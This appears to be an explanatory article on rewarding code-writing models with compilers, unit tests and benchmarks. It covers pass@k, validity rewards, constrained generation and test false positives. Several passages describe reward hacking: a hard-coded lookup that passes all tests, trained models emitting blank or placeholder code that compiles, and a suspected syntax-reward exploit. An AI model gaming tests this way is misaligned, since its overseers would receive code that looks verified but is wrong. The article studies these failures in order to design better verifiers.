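# Compilers, Unit Tests and Benchmark Suites as Rewards for Training Code-Writing Models

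## Programs, automatic checks and learning from reward

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. Like any language model, it produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and this repeats until the program is finished. Programmers use code models to complete a line, write a function from a description or fix a bug in a large project.

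Unlike most other text, a program can be checked by running it, without a human reader. For example, a computer can test a sorting function by running it on a few unsorted lists and checking whether the results are sorted. Developers first used such checks to grade code models and then to train them. In training, the model writes a program, a machine checks it, and the outcome is converted into a number called the reward. The model is then adjusted to increase its reward.

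### Compilers, tests and benchmark suites

A compiler translates a program from the language people write it in into instructions a machine can execute. An interpreter, such as the one that comes with Python, runs the program directly. Both must first use the language's grammar to work out the structure of the text, and they reject text that breaks the grammar. Such violations are called syntax errors, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, include unbalanced brackets, missing colons and inconsistent spacing among them. A program without syntax errors is syntactically valid, but it may still be useless. To be useful, it must also be functionally correct, which means that it does what its specification requires on every permitted input. The specification states what the program should do, in words, examples or logic.

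A unit test runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests for one problem or project form its test suite. Programmers relied on unit tests long before code models existed. Few organizations write all their tests before the code, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, but new code usually enters a project only once its tests pass. Developers often withhold the tests they use to grade a model from that model, and these are called hidden tests.

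A benchmark suite is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks that researchers use to compare models and sometimes to train them. APPS, released by Hendrycks's group, has 10,000 Python problems from coding websites and 131,777 test cases. Half the problems are for training and half are for testing models. HumanEval, from Chen's group at OpenAI, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The group wrote these problems by hand because it had trained its model, Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub, where solutions to many published problems were already available.

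### One task, five programs

Suppose the task is to write a Python function `median(xs)` that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has even length. The test suite has four tests, which check that the function returns 2 for [3,1,2], 5 for [5], 7 for [9,7,8,1,2], and 2.5 for [1,2,3,4]. Here are three attempts.

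```python
# Candidate C
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    return s[n // 2]

# Candidate D
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2

# Candidate E
def median(xs):
    stored = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5,): 5,
              (9, 7, 8, 1, 2): 7, (1, 2, 3, 4): 2.5}
    return stored.get(tuple(xs))
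```

Python counts positions from zero, and `//` divides and rounds down, so `s[n // 2]` is the middle element of a list of odd length. Two more attempts are damaged copies of D. Candidate A lacks the closing bracket after `sorted(xs`. Candidate B has `len(sx)` where D has `len(xs)`. A misspelled name is still valid syntax, so the program starts, then crashes when it reaches the undefined variable.

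| Candidate | Syntactically valid | What happens | Tests passed | Functionally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | never starts | 0 of 4 | no |
| B | yes | crashes on every list | 0 of 4 | no |
| C | yes | returns 3 for [1,2,3,4] | 3 of 4 | no |
| D | yes | returns the median | 4 of 4 | yes |
| E | yes | looks up the four stored answers | 4 of 4 | no |

A verifier is whatever turns an attempt into a reward. With a binary reward (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0), D and E get 1 and the rest get 0. A pass-rate reward, the fraction of tests that pass, gives C 0.75. Neither reward distinguishes D from E, although E fails on [1,2,3], which is the first test in a different order. For any finite set of tests, some incorrect program like E can pass them all.

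### Imitation and its limits

The older way to train a code model is imitation. Developers collect programs that people have written, and at each position training raises the probability of the token the human actually put there. In symbols, for a reference program with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, training minimizes

−Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, task).

Learning to imitate existing code requires no tests and no running of code, and it works surprisingly well. Codex learned by imitation alone and solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, while GPT-3, a general language model of the time, solved none. Training Codex further to imitate standalone functions known to be correct raised the figure to 37.7%.

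The problem with imitation is that its target is one particular text. Suppose D is the reference. A is only one character shorter than D, but it does not run. With Python's statistics module imported, `return statistics.median(xs)` is correct, but it shares almost nothing with D. Training on D alone makes the model less likely to write that line. Many programs can satisfy the same specification, and imitation treats all but one of them as mistakes. Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) call this problem program aliasing in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*.

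A second, subtler weakness is that the model always continues a human's text during imitation but continues its own when it is used. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *CodeRL* that errors can accumulate as a result, since each token depends on earlier ones that may already be wrong.

Resemblance to a reference solution is a poor indicator of whether code works. The standard measure of resemblance, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of tokens that an output shares with a reference. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-Neo's BLEU score rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.1 on interview-level problems and 29.3 on competition problems, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to 0.57% to zero. A far smaller model, GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, had higher BLEU scores than GPT-Neo on the two harder levels but solved fewer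 problems overall. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for the same task overlapped heavily.

Later scores compare program structure as well as text, but this has done little to fix the problem. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a function that checks whether a string is a palindrome. Changing one operator produces a program with a surface similarity of 0.99 to the original, but its outputs never match. A rewrite with a surface similarity of only 0.48 behaves identically. They then took 1,000 pairs of programs with the same behaviour and scored them with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for code that also compares syntax trees and data flow. The scores should not have depended on surface similarity, but their correlation with it was 0.87. In another experiment, CodeBLEU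 gave an average of 0.49 to pairs with the same behaviour and 0.97 to near-copies with different behaviour. The near-copies were deliberately designed to mislead the metric, so this is not the error rate to expect on ordinary code. Still, a model that is nearly right produces this kind of near-copy, as A, B and C do.

### Learning from finished programs

In learning from reward, the model writes a whole program by itself, called a rollout. The verifier runs the program and returns a number as the reward, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded rollouts more probable and those of poorly rewarded ones less probable. Training doesn't compare the program with a reference, so the one-line `statistics.median` solution gets the same reward as D. In reinforcement learning, the general method of learning from trial and reward, the model is called the policy, each token is an action, and the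 reward arrives at the end. When the reward comes from an automatic check instead of human ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The median candidates cover every level of the scale that Le and colleagues used. A program that does not compile gets −1.0 (candidate A), one that crashes gets −0.6 (B), one that runs but fails any test gets −0.3 (C), and one that passes every test gets +1.0 (D and E).

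*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rewards in about fifty papers into checks by tools such as compilers and tests, similarity to a reference, and scores from learned judges. It calls execution the most faithful reward for writing programs from a description, wherever compiler or test feedback exists. Similarity is still used mainly where the code can't be run, for instance in completing a fragment of a line.

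Imitation is still needed, though. Bunel and colleagues could not get good results from reward unless the model had first learned by imitation. This is to be expected, because a model that has never seen code will almost never write a program that passes. When no program passes, every attempt earns the same reward, so there is no basis for favoring one over another.

### Counting successes: pass@k

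Because a code model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it gives different programs on different tries, and one try is a poor guide to what it can do. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. To estimate it, one samples n programs for a problem, with n at least k, counts the c programs that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

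then averages over the problems. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible batches of k, drawn from the n samples, that contain nothing but failures. If fewer than k samples failed, no such batch exists and the value is 1.

Say a model writes ten versions of `median` and three pass all four tests. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the share of samples that pass. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible batches, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917.

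Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.3 as the true chance of success and computing 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, gives an estimate that is too low on average. This calculation amounts to drawing the batch with replacement, so the same failed program can turn up twice. The formula with C is unbiased because any k of the n independent samples are themselves a fair draw of k programs. They used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls pass@k the de facto standard for judging generated code, and *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still computes it with the same formula.

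Counting a problem as solved if any sample passes is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody can pick out the passing program. The version of Codex with extra training on correct functions produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems in 100 tries. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability under the model, it passed for only 44.5% of problems. So for about a third of the problems, the model had written a working program that running the tests identified but its own probabilities did not. Training on reward can be seen as an attempt to close that gap, so that the first sample already passes.

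### Early experiments

Researchers have wanted programs to write programs since nearly the beginning of artificial intelligence. In 1969 Waldinger and Lee used a theorem prover to construct programs from formal specifications. Later systems, such as FlashFill in Excel, constructed programs from a few examples of inputs and outputs.

Seq2SQL (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) was an early neural system with the essentials of the present method. It turned English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The researchers built a collection of 80,654 questions with matching queries over 24,241 tables from Wikipedia. A simple case of aliasing arises when a question asks which males are older than 18. A query can test age and gender in either order and return the same result, but imitation penalizes the order that differs from the reference. The researchers therefore ran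 each generated query against the database and gave it −2 if it was not valid SQL, −1 if it returned the wrong result, and +1 if the result was right. They used this reward to train only the part of the model that writes the query's conditions, and only after a first round of imitation.

Seq2SQL returned the right result for 59.4% of test questions, against 35.9% for an earlier neural parser. Little of this gain came from the reward. Restricting the output to words from the question, the column names and the SQL vocabulary raised the figure to 53.3%, building the structure of a query into the model raised it to 57.1%, and training on reward added the last 2.3 points. Within months, *SQLNet* (Xu, Liu and Song, 2017) described the gain from reward as limited and reached 68.3% without reinforcement learning, by predicting a query's conditions as an unordered set. For these simple SQL queries,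 that design removed the problem the reward was meant to solve.

That solution doesn't work for general programs, whose variants differ by far more than the order of two conditions. Bunel and colleagues worked with Karel, a teaching language with loops and conditionals that moves a robot around a grid. The model saw five pairs of grids, before and after, and had to write a program that explained them. The reward was 1 if the program also got a sixth, held-out pair right, and 0 otherwise. Imitation alone produced a correct program 71.91% of the time and reproduced the reference exactly 39.94% of the time. Adding plain reinforcement learning lowered the share of correct programs to 68.39%. The group had warned that a model already trained by imitation tends to keep sampling the same few programs. A version of reinforcement learning that learned from the model's most probable distinct programs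 reached 75.72%, while exact matches dropped to 8.21%.

That drop partly shows that correctness and resemblance had diverged, but many of the new programs were the same program padded with pointless moves, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. When the group also rewarded variety among the candidates and short running times, correctness rose to 77.12% and exact matches recovered to 32.17%. The benefit was clearest with little data. With 10,000 training examples instead of a million, the share of correct programs rose from 12.58% under imitation to 25.28% under the variant.

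In a parallel project, *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model on correct results without any reference programs. They had to guard against what they call spurious programs, which, like candidate E, reach the right output by coincidence. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in SQL, where a query can count the wrong column and still return the right number.

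All of these systems wrote in small, specialized languages. Le and colleagues brought rewards from unit tests to general Python in 2022, and their model scored a little over 2% at pass@1 and 20% at pass@1000 on APPS. By 2026 the method was routine and applied to a much wider range of tasks. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) argues that most coding tasks, not just the competition problems used in earlier work, are suited to training based on executing code, and describes rewards for both single answers and multi-step tasks.

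## What a compiler can tell: well-formed code as a reward

A compiler can check that a program is well formed without tests, a reference solution, or running the program. Several groups have therefore tried rewarding code models for writing code that compiles. What a model can learn from this reward depends on what the compiler checks, which differs a lot between languages.

### Checks before a program runs

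A compiler first parses the text, and candidate A from the median example fails at this step because its bracket never closes. The next step, name resolution, links every name to the variable or function it stands for. Candidate B fails here because nothing defines `sx`. A type checker then verifies that each operation receives a kind of value it can handle, so that a program can't, for example, divide a number by a piece of text. Static analysers, or linters, look for likely faults in legal code, such as a variable that the program never uses or a line it can never reach.

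*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. An unfinished function has a number called `num` and breaks off at `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` expects text. Adding a semicolon breaks the grammar. Extending the name to `number` refers to something that doesn't exist, `num()` calls a number as if it were a function, and `num, 10` passes a number where the function needs text. Only `num.toString()` is legal. A parser rejects only the semicolon, while a type checker rejects all four mistakes. Across the models tested, 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

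Python parses a program before starting it but checks names and types only as the program runs, so candidate B starts and then crashes. Rust's compiler, which enforces strict rules about types and memory, would reject a Rust version of B. Both languages would accept candidate C, because picking the wrong middle element doesn't break the rules of any language.

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six models on 1,651 contest problems in five languages. Compile errors made up at most 1% of any model's outcomes in Python, but in Rust they made up 6% for the two strongest models and 24% to 42% for the other four. Many mistakes in Python appear only when the program runs. Python programs by Qwen2.5-14B, the weakest model in Rust, crashed in 17% of cases and gave wrong answers in 34%. In Rust, where many of its programs didn't compile, those figures were 13% and 17%. Rust's stricter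 compiler may not explain the whole difference, since the models have probably also seen much less Rust than Python in training.

A reward for compiling is therefore a much weaker signal in Python than in Rust. If nearly every attempt earns the reward, it provides as little information for training as when every attempt fails.

### CompCoder and the blank program

In 2022, models still had plenty of room to improve at writing code that compiles, even in Python. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from CodeGPT, a small model descended from GPT-2. They took 50,000 Python functions of 64 to 96 tokens, removed the last 25 tokens and had the model fill them in. Their system, CompCoder, gave a reward of +1 if the completed function compiled and −1 if it did not. In place of a compiler, they used the Python module `codeop`, which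 checks syntax but not names, so B would have received +1.

The share of generated programs that compiled rose from 46.84% to 94.48%, but their similarity to the original function, measured by single-character edits, barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53. For writing a whole function from a description, the share that compiled rose from 70.3% to 96.2%.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of CompCoder's improvement. Used alone, it brought the compilation rate on the 25-token task to 76.48%. CompCoder also trains a discriminator, a small add-on network that predicts whether a program will compile, to choose among several candidates. The discriminator alone reached 81.96%, and adding reinforcement learning raised that by about 12.5 points. A developer who can run the compiler on every candidate wouldn't need the discriminator.

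The evaluation included no unit tests, so it can't show whether more of the completions were correct. Wang and colleagues concede that compiling does not guarantee correctness, and they name unit tests as the next step.

They also noticed that a string of blank spaces compiles, so a model asked to write a function can return nothing and earn +1 every time. In code completion, the model can likewise add nothing if the given part already compiles. The compiler receives only the program, not the specification, so a blank file earns +1 whether the task was to find a median or to sort a list. A declared return type helps a little because it is a small piece of specification. If the function must return a number, a blank body fails, but `return 0` still passes. Only far richer specifications, of the kind that proof checkers use, can rule out such wrong programs.

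To keep the model away from such outputs, CompCoder subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − β log( π(t | s) / ρ(t | s) ).

Here s is the prompt and t is the output. π(t | s) is the probability that the model in training gives to that output, ρ(t | s) is its probability under a reference copy of the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The more training has raised an output's probability, the larger its penalty. The log ratio averaged over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so the penalty is usually called the KL penalty. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

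Suppose the reference model returns a blank once in a million attempts and training has raised this to one in two. The log ratio is ln(500,000), or about 13.1. With β = 0.1, the blank gets a reward of 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, while a compiling program whose probability has merely doubled gets 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. With β = 0.01, the blank still gets 0.87, so the penalty hardly discourages it. But a large β can also discourage good programs, because the penalty depends on how unusual an output was for the old model and not on its quality. In addition to the penalty, Wang and colleagues counted all-blank outputs as failures and set a minimum length.

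Even if the blank string is banned, many other programs compile but do nothing. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript framework. In one experiment, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter. The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, but the model learned to write a tidy skeleton, with a header and a few labelled inputs, followed by repeated and placeholder tokens. The app compiled but showed a blank page. Visual quality improved only when the group added a second language model that read the source code and scored whether the code did the task.

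### Five rewards on four models

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared validity rewards directly with rewards from tests. They used five rewards:

- **Format:** 1 if a program can be extracted from the model's answer.
- **Syntax:** 1 if Python's parser accepts the program.
- **Similarity:** how closely the program's text and structure match a reference solution.
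- **Static checking:** the program's score from the linter Pylint, divided by 10.
- **Execution:** the pass-rate reward.

Pylint would deduct points from B for its undefined name, which the syntax reward misses. Pylint's graded score also separates programs that a yes-or-no check treats alike. But the score also covers style, and it would not penalize C for its wrong answer.

The group trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write from left to right, like the models described so far. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over many steps, in no fixed order. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and LiveCodeBench (newer, harder problems), in that order.

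| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 88.4 / 82.5 / 29.7 | 84.8 / 85.2 / 33.4 | 65.2 / 70.1 / 13.4 | 70.1 / 76.5 / 17.4 |
| Format | 88.4 / 82.5 / 29.8 | 84.1 / 86.0 / 34.1 | 62.2 / 70.6 / 12.6 | 64.0 / 76.5 / 18.2 |
| Syntax | 89.6 / 84.4 / 29.5 | 84.1 / 86.0 / 33.2 | 49.4 / 65.1 / 10.0 | 66.5 / 79.4 / 16.7 |
| Similarity | 86.6 / 83.9 / 28.0 | 84.1 / 86.8 / 33.6 | 68.9 / 68.8 / 7.1 | 64.0 / 77.0 / 18.8 |
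| Static checking | 85.4 / 86.2 / 30.0 | 85.4 / 86.8 / 33.7 | 67.7 / 72.5 / 15.5 | 73.8 / 78.6 / 18.9 |
| Execution | 91.5 / 85.2 / 29.1 | 84.8 / 86.2 / 33.6 | 59.1 / 72.0 / 12.3 | 68.3 / 78.0 / 19.9 |

The syntax reward changed the two left-to-right models' scores by less than two points on each of these benchmarks. DiffuCoder, however, fell from 65.2% to 49.4% on HumanEval, a loss of 26 problems out of 164. The drop looks real, because the syntax reward also lowered DiffuCoder's score when the group trained on easy problems (to 59.1%) and on medium ones (to 57.3%). Ouyang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to produce code that parses without solving the task, but they did not test this. Their KL penalty was weak (β = 0.01), and every 64 steps they moved the reference copy toward the model being trained, so the penalty did little to limit drift over the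 whole run. Diffusion alone can't explain the drop, because Dream-Coder, also a diffusion model, lost only 3.6 points on HumanEval under the same reward and gained 2.9 on MBPP.

The paper's main claim is that static checking is a strong alternative to execution. If true, this would save a lot of computing time, since running tests roughly doubled the training time of the left-to-right models, but the evidence is thin. Seed-Coder scored 85.4% on HumanEval with static checking and 84.8% with execution, a difference of one problem. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems with more tests, execution led by one problem. Qwen2.5-Coder lost five problems on HumanEval with static checking and gained five with execution.

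The claim therefore rests mostly on the diffusion models. On HumanEval, static checking beat execution by 14 problems for DiffuCoder and by 9 for Dream-Coder. But part of each lead came from execution lowering the model's score. Compared with no training, static checking gained 4 problems for DiffuCoder and 6 for Dream-Coder.

Gains of that size could easily be chance, since every figure comes from a single training run with one random seed. The format reward checks only that code can be extracted, so it should have almost no effect on programming ability, yet Dream-Coder solved ten fewer HumanEval problems when trained with it. When DiffuCoder trained with static checking on medium problems instead of hard ones, it ended at 62.8%, below where it started. On MBPP+, the version of MBPP with more tests, execution matched or beat static checking for all four models. Static checking may be worth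 using where tests are missing or slow, but these runs are not enough evidence that it can replace them.

Static analysis can also supplement tests. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings from a security analyser gets a lower reward than a clean one.

### Giving the model the compiler's messages

A reward reduces everything the compiler found to one number. The error message contains much more, often including the faulty line and the reason for the error. Developers can use this information without training the model, by putting the message in the prompt and asking for a corrected program.

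Nogueira and colleagues allowed two rounds of such corrections. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about 5 points on average, and compile errors fell by 4 points, or 8 in Rust. Wrong answers did not fall, and in Rust they rose by 3 points, presumably because some repaired programs now ran but gave wrong results. The feedback also included test failures and timeouts, so the whole gain can't be attributed to compiler messages.

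Chiarotto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy*, found gains of 3 to 4 points on HumanEval for most of the models they tried. Their feedback included failed assertions as well as error messages. When one model wrote the program and another repaired it, three rounds of repair did no better than one. The remaining errors were mostly faulty logic, which caused half of the failures for one small Qwen model and 70% for a much larger one. A third model, by contrast, failed most often because of syntax errors.

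If a model can use a compiler after deployment and can make a second attempt, the compiler's messages remove much of the need for a validity reward in training. The model can fix an undeclared variable once the compiler reports it, so the reward would mainly save an extra round. The messages can also be used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding each edit a coding agent makes according to how it changes the list of errors and warnings, so that the agent gets credit for a useful repair before it finishes the task.

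### Blocking invalid code during generation

Constrained generation applies the rules of the programming language while the model is still writing. When the model proposes a token, a checker tests whether the program so far, including that token, could still be completed as a valid program. If not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks whole programs and would reject almost any half-written line. With a checker for Python's grammar, the model could not produce candidate A, because it could not start the next statement with the bracket still open.

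Enforcing grammar alone does not prevent most TypeScript compile errors, so Mündler and colleagues built a checker that also tracks names and types. In one example, the code so far is `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but the function requires text. The checker finds that `.toString()` would make the conversion and blocks four illegal continuations. Without the checker, CodeLlama, a model with 34 billion parameters, had written `num, 10`. Across the models tested, the method cut compile errors by more than half. Functional correctness rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, which would take a model from 50% to about 52% or 53%.

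Even that gain is in doubt. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same checker on the same six models, with ten runs per setting, and found that the models produced correct programs more often without the constraint in nearly every case. For Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval at a low temperature (little randomness in choosing tokens), 82.3% of programs were correct without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

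They traced the problem to valid programs that the checker rejects. For example, it does not allow a function to call another that appears further down the file. In one task, a model began writing a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined later. The checker blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, and the resulting program was well typed but wrong. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 freely written programs that compiled.

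A complete checker, one that accepts every valid program, works much better. Biagiola and colleagues built one for TOML, a simple format for configuration files. It raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. It made no difference to a model with 80 billion parameters, which already made almost no syntax mistakes. But small gaps in the checker's grammar can lower scores sharply. When the researchers forbade the optional space before an equals sign, the 80-billion-parameter model's score fell from 62.5% to 1.9%.

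They also trained two models with a validity reward of 1 for each program that passed the TypeScript checker and 0 otherwise, and a KL penalty of β = 0.04. When Gemma-2-2B then wrote freely, the share of its HumanEval programs that compiled rose from 91.8% to 97.9%, but the share that were correct fell from 35.7% to 32.8%, even though the training problems came from the benchmarks themselves. The reward had the same limitations as the checker, so this isn't a pure test of rewarding validity, but the researchers attribute the fall to the reward favouring well-typed but incorrect programs. Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed, since 98.1% of its programs already compiled.

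A complete and fast checker makes a validity reward unnecessary because it prevents the model from producing invalid code. Such a checker is realistic for small formats such as TOML but much harder to build for the type system of a large language. A strong model writing in a common language doesn't need the reward either, since it rarely produces invalid code.

Good tests make a reward for valid code largely redundant, because a program that does not compile passes none of them. Early in training, when no program passes yet, validity can still help by ranking the failures. CodeRL's scale and the one in *RLPF* (2026) both do this. *SLMFix* (2025), which trains small models to repair code in specialised languages, automatically gives validity less weight as more programs become valid. If 20% of the programs in a batch are valid, validity counts for 80% of the reward and a score for matching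 the request counts for 20%. When 90% are valid, validity counts for 10%.

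## What a passing test does and does not show

Candidate C would compile, but a single run on [1,2,3,4] exposes its mistake. Running a program is therefore a stronger check than compiling it, though a few successful runs can't establish that it is functionally correct.

### Every permitted input

Let P be the set of inputs the specification permits, and let S(x, y) mean that y is an acceptable output for input x. A program is functionally correct if, for every x in P, it stops and returns some y for which S(x, y) holds.

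For `median`, P contains every non-empty list of numbers. Candidate D crashes on an empty list, but that doesn't make it incorrect, because the specification excludes empty lists. S can allow several outputs, since many tasks have more than one right answer. Computer scientists also use a weaker notion, partial correctness, under which a program may run forever as long as it never returns a wrong output.

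A test checks a program on one input. If the test is sound and the program fails it, the program is incorrect, however many other tests it passes. A pass establishes correctness only for that input. There are 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, lists of exactly three 32-bit integers, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 2.5 trillion years.

In 1951 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program is correct, so software that reads code cannot replace testing in every case. His proof covers every property of a program's behaviour except those that all programs have or that none have.

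Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for `median`. Take any program Q, and write a new program that first runs Q, ignores the result, and then does what D does. The new program is correct if Q stops, and never answers if Q runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether Q stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

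Rice's theorem still allows people to prove that a particular program is correct, so proof checkers can serve as verifiers. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), cites the theorem in arguing that a perfect verifier is not a realistic goal. Its main argument is more practical, that tests stand in for what somebody wanted, and people often can't fully say what they want until they see a program do something else.

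### Where expected outputs come from

Software engineers call the source of a test's expected outputs a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. A person can work out four medians by hand, but not the outputs for hundreds of large inputs, so developers usually run a reference solution and record what it returns. If the reference is wrong, the test may be wrong too.

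Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five missed edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution with faulty logic, a function that checks whether a date is valid, was missing a pair of brackets. Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the function rejected the 31st of every month. HumanEval's tests did not expose the error.

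Using several reference solutions helps, unless they share a mistake. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output. But *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) started from 32,500 contest problems with supposedly correct programs, and for 6.62% of the problems, all of those programs were wrong. For another 5.85%, an agreement check eliminated every output.

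Some checks need no expected output. Reordering a list should not change its median, and E breaks this rule. Changing the sign of every number should change the sign of the median, but C returns 3 for [1,2,3,4] and −2 for [−1,−2,−3,−4], so at least one of these answers is wrong. These rules only partly specify the median, since a program that always returns 0 satisfies both.

### How often a fault escapes

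If a program is wrong on a share q of the permitted inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently and at random, all n tests miss the fault with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A fault that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected 90% of the time with 10 tests, 37% with 100 and 0.7% with 500. A fault that affects 0.1% of inputs still goes undetected 61% of the time with 500 tests. A 95% chance of catching a fault requires about 3/q tests, or 300 for the first fault and 3,000 for the second.

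Real tests are not random samples, so they can do much better or much worse than this. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A program that ignores this rule is wrong for three years in every 400, and ten random years would miss the fault 93% of the time. A tester who knows the rule needs only one test, the year 1900. But a hundred tests that all use lists of odd length would not catch candidate C.

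### How many rewarded programs are correct

A test suite that catches 95% of wrong programs sounds strict. Whether it is strict enough depends on how often the model is right. Let a be the share of attempts that are correct and e the share of wrong attempts that pass anyway, and assume that every correct attempt passes. By Bayes' rule, the share of rewarded programs that are correct is

a / (a + (1 − a)e).

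Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem and 50 are correct. If all the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones pass the tests, about 48 wrong programs are rewarded along with the 50 correct ones, so only about 51% of the rewarded programs are correct.

| Attempts that are correct | Correct among rewarded, if 5% of wrong attempts pass | Correct among rewarded, if 0.5% pass |
|---|---|---|
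| 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |

Hard problems therefore need stricter tests than easy ones. For 95% of rewarded programs to be correct, a test suite can pass 5% of wrong attempts if half of all attempts are correct, but only about 0.05% if one in a hundred is correct. Yet hard problems may well have weaker tests. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) expect test coverage to get worse as problems get harder.

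Published false-positive rates are hard to compare because some researchers report the share of wrong programs that pass, which is 5% in the example, while others report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is 49%.

### Counting the wrong programs that pass

Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval to measure how much its original tests missed. They showed ChatGPT each reference solution and asked for about 30 difficult inputs, then varied these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They also rewrote the faulty reference solutions and used the corrected versions to determine the expected outputs. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.1. They called the extended benchmark HumanEval+ and the framework that produced it EvalPlus.

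Nearly all of the 26 models scored lower on the new tests. GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about one in seven of its programs that had counted as correct failed. One of ChatGPT's programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The program passed the original tests because their results happened to come out sorted, but it failed when both lists were [6,8,1].

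The ranking of models also changed. On HumanEval, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT tied at 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%.

Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. The group picked about 14 tests per task because they had caught other models' wrong programs, and these lowered GPT-4's score to 78.7%, close to the result with the full set. Another selection of about 11 tests per task, which ran every branch of the reference solution that the full set ran, lowered it only to 86.0%. Running every part of a program is evidently not enough to find its faults, and the choice of inputs mattered more than their number.

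Li and colleagues had counted false positives by hand a year earlier, while building AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. They collected problems from Codeforces, a contest website that doesn't display its longer tests in full, so their copies of the problems lacked many of the large test inputs. From each dataset, they picked 50 problems that their model had apparently solved and examined one passing program per problem.

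| Dataset | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before additions | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

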